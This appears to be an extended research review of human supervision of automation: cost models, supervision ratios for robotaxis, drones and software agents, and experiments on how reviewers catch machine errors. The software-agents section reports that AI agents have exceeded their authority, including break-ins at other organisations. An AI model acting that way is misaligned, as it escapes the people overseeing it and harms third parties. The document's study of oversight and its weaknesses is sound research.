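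A small amount of human work can still make up most of the cost of a task. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. If handling a case takes $90 of machine work and a $10 human check, the check is a tenth of the cost. If the machine work falls to 90 cents, the same check makes up 92 per cent of the cost, and the total can never fall below $10. The check's share rises because the example assumes that nothing can replace it. As the share rises, firms also have more reason to look for a replacement, because nearly all the remaining savings would eventually have to come from the check.

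*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that some work can stay with people, without assuming that any task is beyond machines, because near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. If halving a system's error rate always takes ten times as much training data, for example, cutting errors from 8 per cent to 4 takes ten times the data and cutting them to 2 per cent takes a hundred times, while each step saves half as much labour as the one before. Eventually it is cheaper to pay people to handle the remaining errors. Partial automation could therefore be permanent, since firms would have no reason to automate further unless costs changed.

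Li and colleagues estimated the trade-off for computer vision, using 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 experts that covered how accurate a system would have to be. For firms that develop their own systems, automation made economic sense for about 11 per cent of the wages paid for such tasks, and most of that automation was partial. When one supplier sells the same system to every firm, it can spread the cost of accuracy over all its customers, and its systems then leave only a small part of each automated task to people. General-purpose AI models already reach customers this way, so the second result is probably the better guide to them.

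### Machines and people with different strengths

In Ide and Talamàs's earlier model, the human solver and the machine differ only in how much they know, so the human succeeds less often as the machine improves. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) allows them to know different things.

For example, a machine might solve 60 of 100 problems and refer the other 40 to a person, who solves 20 of them. Neither can solve the remaining 20. The person could have solved 40 of the original 100 alone, so the machine has raised the person's success rate from 40 to 50 per cent, mostly by removing problems the person could not have solved. In the model, this success rate is also the wage, because machines are plentiful and human time is scarce.

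The machine then improves at what it was bad at, learning to solve 5 problems that the person used to solve and 12 that neither could. It now refers 23 problems to the person, who solves 15 of them, or 65 per cent. The wage rises by almost a third and the number of machines per person rises from 2.5 to 4.3, even though fewer problems need a person. Better machines can thus make each supervisor more valuable by wasting less of their time.

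The gain can turn into a loss if people can build on a machine's partial work. If the person could already solve those 12 shared failures by using what the machine had worked out, the success rate on referrals would fall from 80 per cent before the improvement to 65 per cent after it. Ide and Talamàs derive both the gain and the loss. Their model can't predict how many people will have jobs, because it assumes that everyone works. In the model, workers get the benefit only if computing power is abundant, and the owners of the machines get it if computing power is scarce. The favourable result also requires that people can still do something the machine can't, because otherwise they couldn't solve any of the referrals alone.

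### Machines that check machines

Firms that find human checking too expensive will be tempted to have a second machine do it. Catalini and colleagues include this option in their model, where the cost of a machine check falls towards zero as computing power grows. They object that the two machines may make the same mistakes. If a machine gets 1 per cent of 10,000 results wrong and the checker misses 5 per cent of those errors, 5 errors go unnoticed. If the checker has many of the same blind spots and misses 60 per cent, 60 go unnoticed. The firm sees cheap checking and few reported errors in both cases.

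Catalini and colleagues assume that a machine checker's errors are strongly correlated with those of the machine it checks, and they apply a large penalty to all machine checking. But their argument for the penalty concerns machines with the same design or training data. A checker built by another company on other data might share fewer errors with the first machine. A human reviewer who has already read the machine's answer isn't fully independent either. So the objection is strong against a model that reviews its own work, but weaker against machine checking in general.

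The paper's definitions also make it hard to say how much checking will stay human. Once a check becomes measurable, as when programmers turn a reviewer's judgement into a software test, it counts as execution in the model. Human verification then includes only the checks that nobody has yet learned to measure, and there may be many of these today but few later. The paper calls the arrangement with a human in the loop unstable.

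Part of the reason is that supervisors may help to replace themselves. When an expert corrects a machine, the firm can keep the correction as training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" and write it as

growth of knowledge = research + β × time spent on supervision,

where β is the rate at which firms capture what experts do. More knowledge lowers the cost to automate, so today's supervision reduces tomorrow's need for it. Experts as a group might gain by withholding their corrections, but one who refuses loses the pay while a competitor supplies something similar. The capture rate is another assumption, and the authors leave this mechanism out of their core model. It would finish off supervision only if the supply of new kinds of exception ran out. In a changing world, experts may keep meeting cases that no earlier correction covers.

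### The loss of junior work

Reviewers usually learn to judge work by doing it. If machines take over the work that beginners do, the next generation of reviewers may never acquire the necessary judgement. Catalini and colleagues express this in a learning equation, given here with shorter symbols:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (M + σP)^(1 − γ) − d × S.

S is a person's stock of experience. E is time spent on education, M is time spent on routine work that machines can take over, and P is time spent practising in simulations. The parameters σ and γ both lie between 0 and 1; σ measures how realistic the simulations are, and γ is the weight of theory relative to practice. The speed of learning is δ, and d is the rate at which experience fades. People gain experience by combining study with practice, and they lose a constant fraction of it over time. The equation multiplies study by practice, so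 someone who studies but never practises gains nothing.

In a simpler version of the model, experience settles at (M + P) ÷ d, where M and P are the shares of working time spent on routine tasks and simulated practice, and d is the share of experience lost each year. For someone with M at 40 per cent, P at 10 per cent and d at 10 per cent, experience settles at 5. If machines take over three-quarters of the routine tasks, it settles at 2, and the cost-to-verify formula makes each check 2.5 times as expensive. Simulated practice would have to rise from 10 to 40 per cent of working time to restore experience to 5. Somebody would have to pay for that, since practice produces nothing to sell. The extra practice may not fully solve the problem either, because the paper argues that machines can take over any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

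The decline in experience follows from an equation in which only routine work and simulated practice add to experience, so supervising teaches people nothing. But a reviewer who finds out how cases ended presumably learns something. The higher cost of checking also depends on wages staying the same. In an extension where pay rises faster than experience, a more experienced reviewer costs more per check, so losing experience need not raise the cost.

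Gan adds a delay between a cut in junior hiring and a fall in the number of senior evaluators, which depends on how many juniors started years earlier. Suppose juniors take ten years to become senior, seniors leave at 3.3 per cent a year and firms halve their junior hiring. The number of seniors stays the same for a decade, so a firm that checked after five years would see no decline. The number then starts to fall towards half its old level, and takes about another 21 years to get halfway there.

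No data yet cover that long a period, and Gan describes the prediction as untested. The evidence on its first step, a fall in junior employment, is mixed. Gan cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment at American firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI fell by about 9 per cent within six quarters, relative to firms that did not, mainly because the advertising firms hired fewer people. But Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that occupations exposed to AI are often also suited to working from home. When they accounted for both factors, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often vanished. Gan's own test found no effect on young workers' employment, although it could not measure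 hiring.

### Limiting machines to advice

A government could keep people at work by allowing machines to advise but not to act. In Ide and Talamàs's earlier model, this always lowers total output. People have to start every task themselves, so their time limits the number of tasks, and some computing power goes unused.

The same idle computing power explains why the least knowledgeable workers gain most. Suppose a machine can solve 85 per cent of problems, and takes an hour to do a task but half an hour to answer a question. If it may only advise, there is more machine time than anyone can use, so renting it costs nothing. A person with no knowledge can then solve 85 per cent of problems with its help and keep the full value, 0.85 per task. If the machine may also work alone, an hour of its time is worth 0.85, so half an hour of advice costs the person 0.425 and leaves them with half as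 much.

The most knowledgeable people prefer machines that can act, because they can supervise many of them. Advice-only machines can also reduce the value of what experts know. Ide and Talamàs prove that some people always lose from advice-only machines if the machines are good enough for anyone to use. The proof assumes abundant computing power and firms with at most two layers.

This result accounts for the output lost to rules that keep decisions human, but not for the possible benefits of those rules. The machines in the model never give a wrong answer that looks right, so keeping a person in charge prevents no errors. The model also assigns no value to having a human decide. A rule that lowers output in the model could still be worth having if people catch enough mistakes or if those affected care who decides.

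### Work after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He divides it into bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which growth can do without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. In the earlier example, a person could charge $10 for the check because nothing could replace it. Once a computer can do it for $1, the person can't charge much more than that.

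Restrepo derives these results by assuming that computers can supervise work as well as execute it, while Gan assumes that they cannot supervise it. They disagree about whether responsibility for a judgement is a service that a machine could provide or something that only a person can have, and neither model can settle this. Catalini and colleagues take a position in between. In fields such as medical diagnosis and sentencing, they expect people to earn money by taking responsibility for a machine's output, for as long as they can check it well enough to accept the risk.

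Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask what should happen if machines drive down the value of human labour. They conclude that a welfare-maximising planner would phase out work, starting with the people who are least productive and least satisfied in their jobs, and give them an income by other means. Some jobs could still outlast full automation because people want a human to do them. Judges might keep their jobs for that reason, but remote assistants probably would not, since a passenger stuck at a road closure has little reason to care who or what finds the way around it.

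## Supervision ratios recorded in working systems

The number of looms each weaver tended in American cotton mills is one of the longest records of a supervision ratio. A weaver tended about two looms in the early decades of the power loom and could tend eighteen by 1902. The looms wove by themselves while the weaver refilled empty shuttles, tied broken threads and watched for faults that would spoil the cloth if a loom kept running.

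James Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines... or Better Workers?*, estimated how long weavers spent on each task, and so could separate the effect of inventions from that of skill. The inventions included looms that stopped when a thread broke and, in the 1890s, looms that replaced their own empty bobbins. But Bessen found that much of the growth in output per weaver came from weavers learning to spend less time watching each loom.

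In the fan-out formula, inventions like these mostly lengthen the time a loom runs unaided, and skill shortens the time the weaver spends on it. If a loom runs three times as long between stops and each stop takes the weaver a third as long, one weaver can tend roughly nine times as many looms. Either change alone, if large enough, could produce the same increase. Modern ratios are ambiguous in the same way, since a company whose ratio doubles may have better software or faster staff.

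Airliner flight crews have also shrunk, but they have stayed at two people for decades. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could carry a flight crew of five: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios, navigation computers and automatic engine monitoring replaced the last three, and by the 1980s manufacturers were designing large airliners for two pilots.

The second pilot's job is harder to automate than the navigator's was, because much of it is checking the first pilot and taking over if the first falls ill. Manufacturers proposed a smaller step, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded after a review in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep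 or become ill without anyone noticing, or make an error that a colleague would have caught. A more reliable autopilot does little about these risks unless it can also detect that the pilot is incapacitated and land the aircraft.

### Robotaxi fleets

The steepest recent rise was at WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company. Its ratio of remote assistants to vehicles went from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40 by the end of 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Tony Han, the chief executive, gave the figure when describing WeRide's operations in China, where it had more than 800 robotaxis. If all of them were on the road, 1:40 would mean about 20 assistants on duty, compared with 80 at 1:10. Han told investors that the new ratio made the cost of labour "marginal".

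The ratio is much lower in at least one other country. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, reports one operator for every three WeRide cars in Saudi Arabia, and one for every 20 cars at Pony.ai, another Chinese company. Both figures come second-hand from an industry newsletter. The low Saudi ratio would not be surprising, because WeRide began commercial rides in Riyadh only in the last quarter of 2025, and small fleets have low ratios under the square-root rule. Local rules or unfamiliar streets could also explain it.

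Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* notes that Waymo kept its staffing confidential until February 2026. The article says 70 people "oversee" the fleet, a description Waymo rejects.

| Fleet | Date | Vehicles per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, China | 2024 | 10 | WeRide |
| WeRide, China | End of 2025 | 40 | WeRide |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | Early 2026 | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |
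| Pony.ai | Early 2026 | 20 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | Division of 3,000 vehicles by about 70 assistants, from Waymo |

Elektroniktidningen treats the number of operators per vehicle as a measure of how mature the technology is, but acknowledges that the services differ in many ways. One difference is how far the cars drive. Waymo reports more than four million miles a week, or about 300 kilometres per car per day. WeRide reports an average of 15 trips per car per day, each about five kilometres long, or 75 kilometres with passengers. Even if WeRide's cars drive another 75 kilometres empty, they cover only half the distance of Waymo's. A Waymo assistant therefore supports roughly twice as much driving as a WeRide assistant, although the two companies have almost the same number of assistants per car.

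Waymo's figures also set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 106 seconds per ride, including breaks, idle time and the work of the team that deals with collisions. Each ride takes about ten miles of driving, counting the empty miles between passengers. If those ten miles take half an hour, assistants supply no more than 6 per cent of the time a driver would. The true share must be lower, because assistants can't be busy every second, but the public figures don't show how much lower.

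In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, said the company needs only three people per 100 robotaxis to keep daily operations running. This is the most ambitious number of 2026 and the hardest to interpret, because it may not include remote assistants. Lou was answering an analyst who had asked about remote assistance as well as charging and maintenance, but he dealt mainly with work at the depot, where the cars find their own chargers and park themselves. At the spring ratio of one operator per 20 cars, remote assistance alone would take five people per 100, so either the three leave those people out or the ratio had improved a good deal since then. Lou did claim a significant improvement in staffing for both the remote and the ground teams, but he gave no figure for either.

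It is also unclear whether Lou meant people on duty or all employees. If each post takes 4.7 employees to cover day and night, three people on duty per 100 cars would mean Pony.ai employs about 14 people per 100 cars, while three employees per 100 cars would mean about one person on duty per 157 cars. Lou compared his figure with traditional taxis, which he said need 100 drivers per 100 cars, but a taxi that runs day and night also needs more than one driver.

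### Markey's inquiry

None of these ratios shows how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the seven companies would disclose that figure. The senator had asked for it both as the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip and as the share of sessions in which a person's input changed what the car was going to do.

The companies gave different reasons for refusing. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors how fast its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests for help differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. Interiano, writing for Aurora, answered only that the frequency varies. May Mobility has a point, because a request at Waymo can be anything from a check on whether the cabin is clean to a suggested path around an obstacle, and a company that counted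 only the second kind would report fewer requests even if its cars drove no better. But this is a reason to agree on a definition, and Markey's second question was already limited to interventions that altered the car's plan.

Motional's letter gave the most specific figure in the replies. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6 per cent. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions. The total would have dropped by almost nine-tenths if other requests stayed constant, but it could have fallen much less, or not at all, if they grew as the cars took on harder routes. The change in share is therefore weak evidence of progress, although it suggests that engineers can nearly eliminate a particular kind of exception once they understand it.

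The letters also describe jobs too different for one ratio to cover. Most of the companies limit their assistants to advice. Tesla's operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, and an operator who is driving one car can hardly help another. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it had never used the tool outside training. Although Waymo has one assistant for every 43 cars, a free assistant cannot necessarily help any car, because each may answer only the types of request they are certified for, and the collision team works only from the United States.

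### The school bus

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, citing the Waymo car that passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The office suggests the assistant may have lacked an American driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff in the Philippines, or may have seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. It offers no evidence for either explanation.

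A simpler explanation would apply to any assistant, wherever they sit. Waymo's letter describes software that rejects a suggested path if current conditions make it unsafe, and gives the example of a car that waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. This second check works when the software can detect the danger. But when a car sends a person a question about what is in front of it, the reason is that its software could not identify it with confidence. The check is likely to be weakest in these cases, because the software may have little basis for rejecting the person's answer.

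Assistants can also give a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness as well as handling time, withdraws their certification immediately for mistakes, and retrains them before they return. Those measures seem sensible, but nobody outside the company knows how often the answers are wrong. One incident among millions of miles can't establish an error rate, but it does show that an assistant who only gives advice can still cause a car to break the law. This matters because several companies told the senator that advice leaves the car in full control.

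### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm before they crossed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests came in a concentrated spike. Assistants fell behind, and some cars stood still in the street waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

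The total work was probably small. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 assistants could have finished them all in 50 minutes. The failure came from requests arriving together, as the batch formula for staffing would predict, and a ratio measured on an ordinary day did not reveal that risk. Caution also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a safeguard in the early days of the service, and its letter to the senator two months after the failure still described requests from cars that could confidently proceed as a "helpful safety redundancy". The checks may well add safety on a normal day, but on 20 December they left cars queuing for human confirmation in a situation the cars could mostly handle themselves.

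Waymo responded by changing its software so that cars know about a power cut and cross more decisively. Other companies try to keep requests from piling up. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will call in more staff and, if necessary, withdraw robotaxis from service. Withdrawing cars protects the ratio but would leave passengers with fewer cars just when they might want one. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou describes a dispatching system that spaces out cars heading for the same junction, and another that alerts the whole fleet when a road is blocked. Both could stop a single closed road from producing dozens of questions. The company's description is not enough to tell whether they would have coped with a third of a city losing its lights.

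### Who and what the ratio leaves out

The number of cars used to calculate a supervision ratio can be too high. WeRide describes its 800 cars in China as a commercial and testing fleet, and test cars may have someone on board. In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, the chief executive refers to a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, while the finance chief refers to about 2,000 vehicles "produced", some of which may not be carrying passengers. If a company divides the number of cars it has built by the number of assistants on duty, it will report more cars per assistant when new cars are delivered, even if they have not yet entered service.

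Even at the remote desk, a ratio can undercount staff by leaving out people on break. Assistants at May Mobility get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and half an hour for lunch, a total of 80 minutes in a working day of eight and a quarter hours. If Waymo's 70 include people on break, and breaks take the same share of their time, about 59 are available at any moment. The ratio of available assistants to cars would then be 1:51, which looks more efficient although the work is the same.

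The larger omission is everyone who works near the cars. In its letter, Waymo calls the assistants a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet. It lists mechanics, cleaners, electricians, security guards, facilities managers and professional drivers who test the technology, and puts the number of jobs in the cities it serves in the hundreds. These people don't supervise the cars' driving, so a supervision ratio should leave them out, but it is then misleading to use that ratio to estimate how much labour a driverless taxi saves.

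Field crews are a harder case because they do part of the supervisor's job. When Motional can't solve a problem remotely, it may send someone to the car. *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* says Pony.ai's rescue staff will reach a car within minutes. Responding that quickly requires crews across the whole service area, so their number depends on the size of the city and its traffic as much as on the number of cars. Pony.ai added more than 300 square kilometres in Guangzhou in the first part of 2026. An expansion that large requires more crews even if the new cars never need a remote assistant. A denser fleet in the same area would spread the cost of each crew over more cars.

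Some of the staff work for other companies. WeRide supplies the driving software, and its partners own and operate the vehicles. Pony.ai has similar arrangements abroad, with Verne running cars in Croatia and ComfortDelGro in Singapore. This reduces the technology company's own staff, but not necessarily the number of people the service needs. WeRide also says its numbers for "grid operators" have improved along with those for remote assistants, but it doesn't define the term or give a figure.

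Sharing staff between services makes the count even less clear. Pony.ai plans to run delivery trucks that use the same remote assistants and ground crews as its taxis. By the square-root rule, the larger pool should need less spare capacity per vehicle. But a ratio for taxis alone will then depend on how the company divides its assistants' time between taxis and trucks.

Finally, people check the work afterwards. Tesla audits selected remote sessions every week, Waymo's team leaders review samples of their assistants' answers, and May Mobility replays poorly handled sessions as training simulations. Engineers do similar work on the driving software. According to *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, preparing the cars for a new city used to take dozens of engineers, who studied local problems one by one. An automated system now finds the problems and proposes solutions, and the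 few people who remain mostly verify the results. If so, supervision has moved from the road to the office, where one decision about the software affects every car in the fleet. Ratios of cars to assistants leave out all these reviewers, although a mistake of theirs could do more damage than a wrong answer to a single car.

### Delivery drones

The law often limits how many drones one person can supervise. The basic American rules for small commercial drones allow a pilot to be in charge of only one aircraft at a time. To have one pilot oversee several, a company needs a waiver or other special approval, which delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing have obtained. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed standing rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, the drone largely flies itself, and a "flight coordinator" oversees it and can intervene.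 Companies with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have up to 100 delivery drones active at once.

That limit applies to a company's fleet and does not set a number of drones per coordinator. An approved ratio shows what the regulator would accept on the evidence it had, which may be far below what the machines could manage. Drones also have less time than cars to wait for help. A robotaxi can stand at the kerb until somebody is free, but a hovering drone drains its battery, so it must be able to turn back or land safely on its own. A drone that can do this reliably needs little from its coordinator in an emergency. If drones can't, even a low ratio might not be safe, because two of them can get into trouble at the same time.

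### Software agents

The largest numbers now come from software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported 30,000 agents running at once. This figure can't be converted to a supervision ratio without the number of people responsible for the agents. It does show that the supply of machines is no longer much of a constraint, because an engineer can start another agent in seconds, while a taxi company has to buy another car before it can improve its ratio.

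Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, comes closer to a ratio, with about 50 workflows and one engineer. These are not comparable with 50 cars, because a workflow can involve several agents and the 50 need not all have run at the same time. A port is also unusually well suited to this approach. The old version of the program shows what the new one should do, and automated tests can compare the two, so verification, in the terms of the span formula, takes little effort. An engineer who asked 50 agents to design new products would have no old version to compare them with.

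Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how closely people watch its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which is the move from level 5 to level 6 on the scale of automation. The interruptions may be a sign of careful supervision, but experienced users may also give the agent harder work.

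The study found that the longest 0.1 per cent of turns, or stretches of unaided work, nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to more than 45 by January 2026. Turns that long would let one person keep many agents busy. But the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and at that pace a person who reads each result before replying can handle very few. The number of agents an engineer can supervise therefore depends heavily on the kind of task, and the record lengths companies report are a poor guide to ordinary work.

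*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. One person could still supervise many agents if the interventions are short. Suppose each task takes an agent six hours, half the tasks need one intervention, and each intervention takes 15 minutes. One person could then support 48 agents. If that person also spends half an hour checking each finished task, the number falls to fewer than ten, and checking takes up most of the person's time.

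Checking is also the easiest part to skip or leave to somebody else. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents had exceeded their authority, including break-ins at other organisations. An engineer who accepts the output of 50 agents without reading it has a ratio of 1:50 that day. The colleagues who review the code next week, the staff who maintain it and the customers who find the faults all share the supervision, but no published count of agents per engineer includes their time.

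## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

A human check makes a machine's output more accurate only if the reviewer is sometimes right where the machine is wrong. That can happen because the reviewer has information the machine lacks or makes mistakes on different cases.

AI reviewers with different blind spots can catch more errors together than the best one catches alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Litvak did not count false alarms, although enough of them can cancel the benefit of a check.

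### The break-even error rate

Let e be the machine's error rate and d the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. Let f be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f.

The left-hand term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the right-hand term covers those the reviewer introduces. Suppose d is 60 per cent and f is 3 per cent. If the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, review cuts the error rate to 6.7 per cent. If the machine is wrong in only 1 per cent, review raises it to about 3.4 per cent, because in every thousand cases the reviewer fixes six errors and creates about thirty. Review breaks even when

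e = f ÷ (d + f),

which is about 4.8 per cent here. When a machine is reliable, avoiding false overrides matters more than catching errors. A reviewer who caught every error but still had a false override rate of 3 per cent would bring the break-even down only to 2.9 per cent. Cutting false overrides to 0.3 per cent, with d still at 60, would bring it down to 0.5.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and review as free. If a machine error does harm H, a false override does harm h and each review costs c, review is worthwhile when

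e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × h + c.

A control system might make one disastrous error in 10,000 decisions, at a cost of $10 million, while a needless override costs $1,000 and a review costs $50. With the same d and f, each review prevents $600 of expected harm and costs about $80, so review is clearly worthwhile even though it raises the number of wrong decisions per 10,000 from one to about 300. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes the same point about radiology and bail, where a rare error may be extremely harmful. But the reviewer has to be able to catch the disastrous errors in particular. If those errors look so unfamiliar that the reviewer catches only 5 per cent of them, each review prevents $50 of expected harm, which is less than the $80 it costs.

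The catch rate may also fall as the machine improves, even if the reviewer behaves sensibly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to find an error. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. To minimise total time, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, for less than a minute if it is wrong in 1 per cent, and not at all below 0.85 per cent. The catch rate therefore falls from 92 per cent at the 10 per cent error rate to 15 per cent at the 1 per cent rate. The share of outputs with an undetected error stays at 0.85 per cent throughout, so the better machine saves time without making the finished work more accurate.

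In Lijo's model, the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, so the model overstates the benefit of checking. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases but the reviewer believes it is wrong in 1 per cent, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each task, but dealing with the missed errors turns that saving into a net loss of about half an hour. To be 95 per cent confident that the machine's error rate is below the 0.85 per cent threshold, someone must check 352 outputs and find no errors.

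### When errors are rare

The best-known argument that automation weakens its own supervisors is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that as an automated system does more, its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Mitchell and her co-authors think the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

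People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even over a short period. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells when these made up 10 per cent of the total, and a smaller share when they made up half. The students knew the proportions in advance. They also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, which suggests that they were more inclined to answer "healthy".

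The students weren't checking a machine's answers, but a person who checks a reliable machine's answers also sees mostly items with nothing wrong. An error rate of 10 per cent would be high for many machines. If the effect carries over, both the catch rate and the false override rate fall as the machine improves. The break-even then depends on which falls faster, and values of d and f measured on an older, worse machine may be wrong for the new one.

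Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that the majority verdict of seven students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did. This happens because majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members only if each member is right more often than not. If three reviewers each catch 40 per cent of errors independently, a majority of them will catch only 35 per cent.

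### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. To measure the first effect strictly, researchers ask for a person's judgement before showing the advice, then count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, explains that this excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, uses a similar measure. It acknowledges that the method can't detect overlooked problems, because participants always receive advice before they can change their answer.

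In a larger experiment, the catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had prepared them. Workers corrected 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures, such as numbers with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. For one company, the suggested figure was right but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and 79 per cent of workers wrongly overrode it.

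Better machines will probably stop confusing digits before they stop misapplying rules. If half of a machine's errors are confused digits, which workers catch 82 per cent of the time, and half are misapplied rules, which they catch 31 per cent of the time, the overall catch rate is about 57 per cent. Once the machine stops confusing digits, the rate drops to 31 per cent, even though the workers are as careful as before.

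Beck and colleagues also found that workers flagged fewer errors when they had to enter the right value for each one. They present this as a drawback of making corrections laborious, but the same workers also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse. People with a low opinion of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias rather than the difficulty of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

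### Watching several vehicles

Monitoring several machines makes it harder to notice problems, but monitoring too few can also lead to mistakes. For *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated self-driving vehicles, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. Participants watched video from the vehicles and called in a separate operator if a vehicle seemed stuck. They had the best grasp of the situation with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could watch nine for short periods without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to call the operator when a vehicle didn't need help.

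The university's announcement, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says that one person can safely monitor up to five and that performance dropped considerably at nine. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own summary. Five is better understood as the number at which participants did best than as a safety limit. The participants were experienced drivers with little monitoring experience, and they took 13 seconds to respond on average. That is quick enough when a vehicle has stopped, the only kind of problem tested. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h would travel about 180 metres in that time, so the result doesn't show that someone monitoring it could prevent a collision.

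The vehicles also had trouble far more often than a good fleet would. Each had an incident that might require help about every ten minutes, so a person watching five vehicles had to deal with one about every two minutes. This tests how well people cope with being busy, but not whether they stay alert through an uneventful shift.

In a further analysis of the experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that participants mostly did what the vehicle's messages suggested. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle asked for help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. The 94 per cent figure includes cases where a vehicle had stopped for no good reason without asking for help, so it doesn't measure how well people avoided needless interventions. Following the messages is sensible if they are reliable, but it makes the person less useful as an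 independent check.

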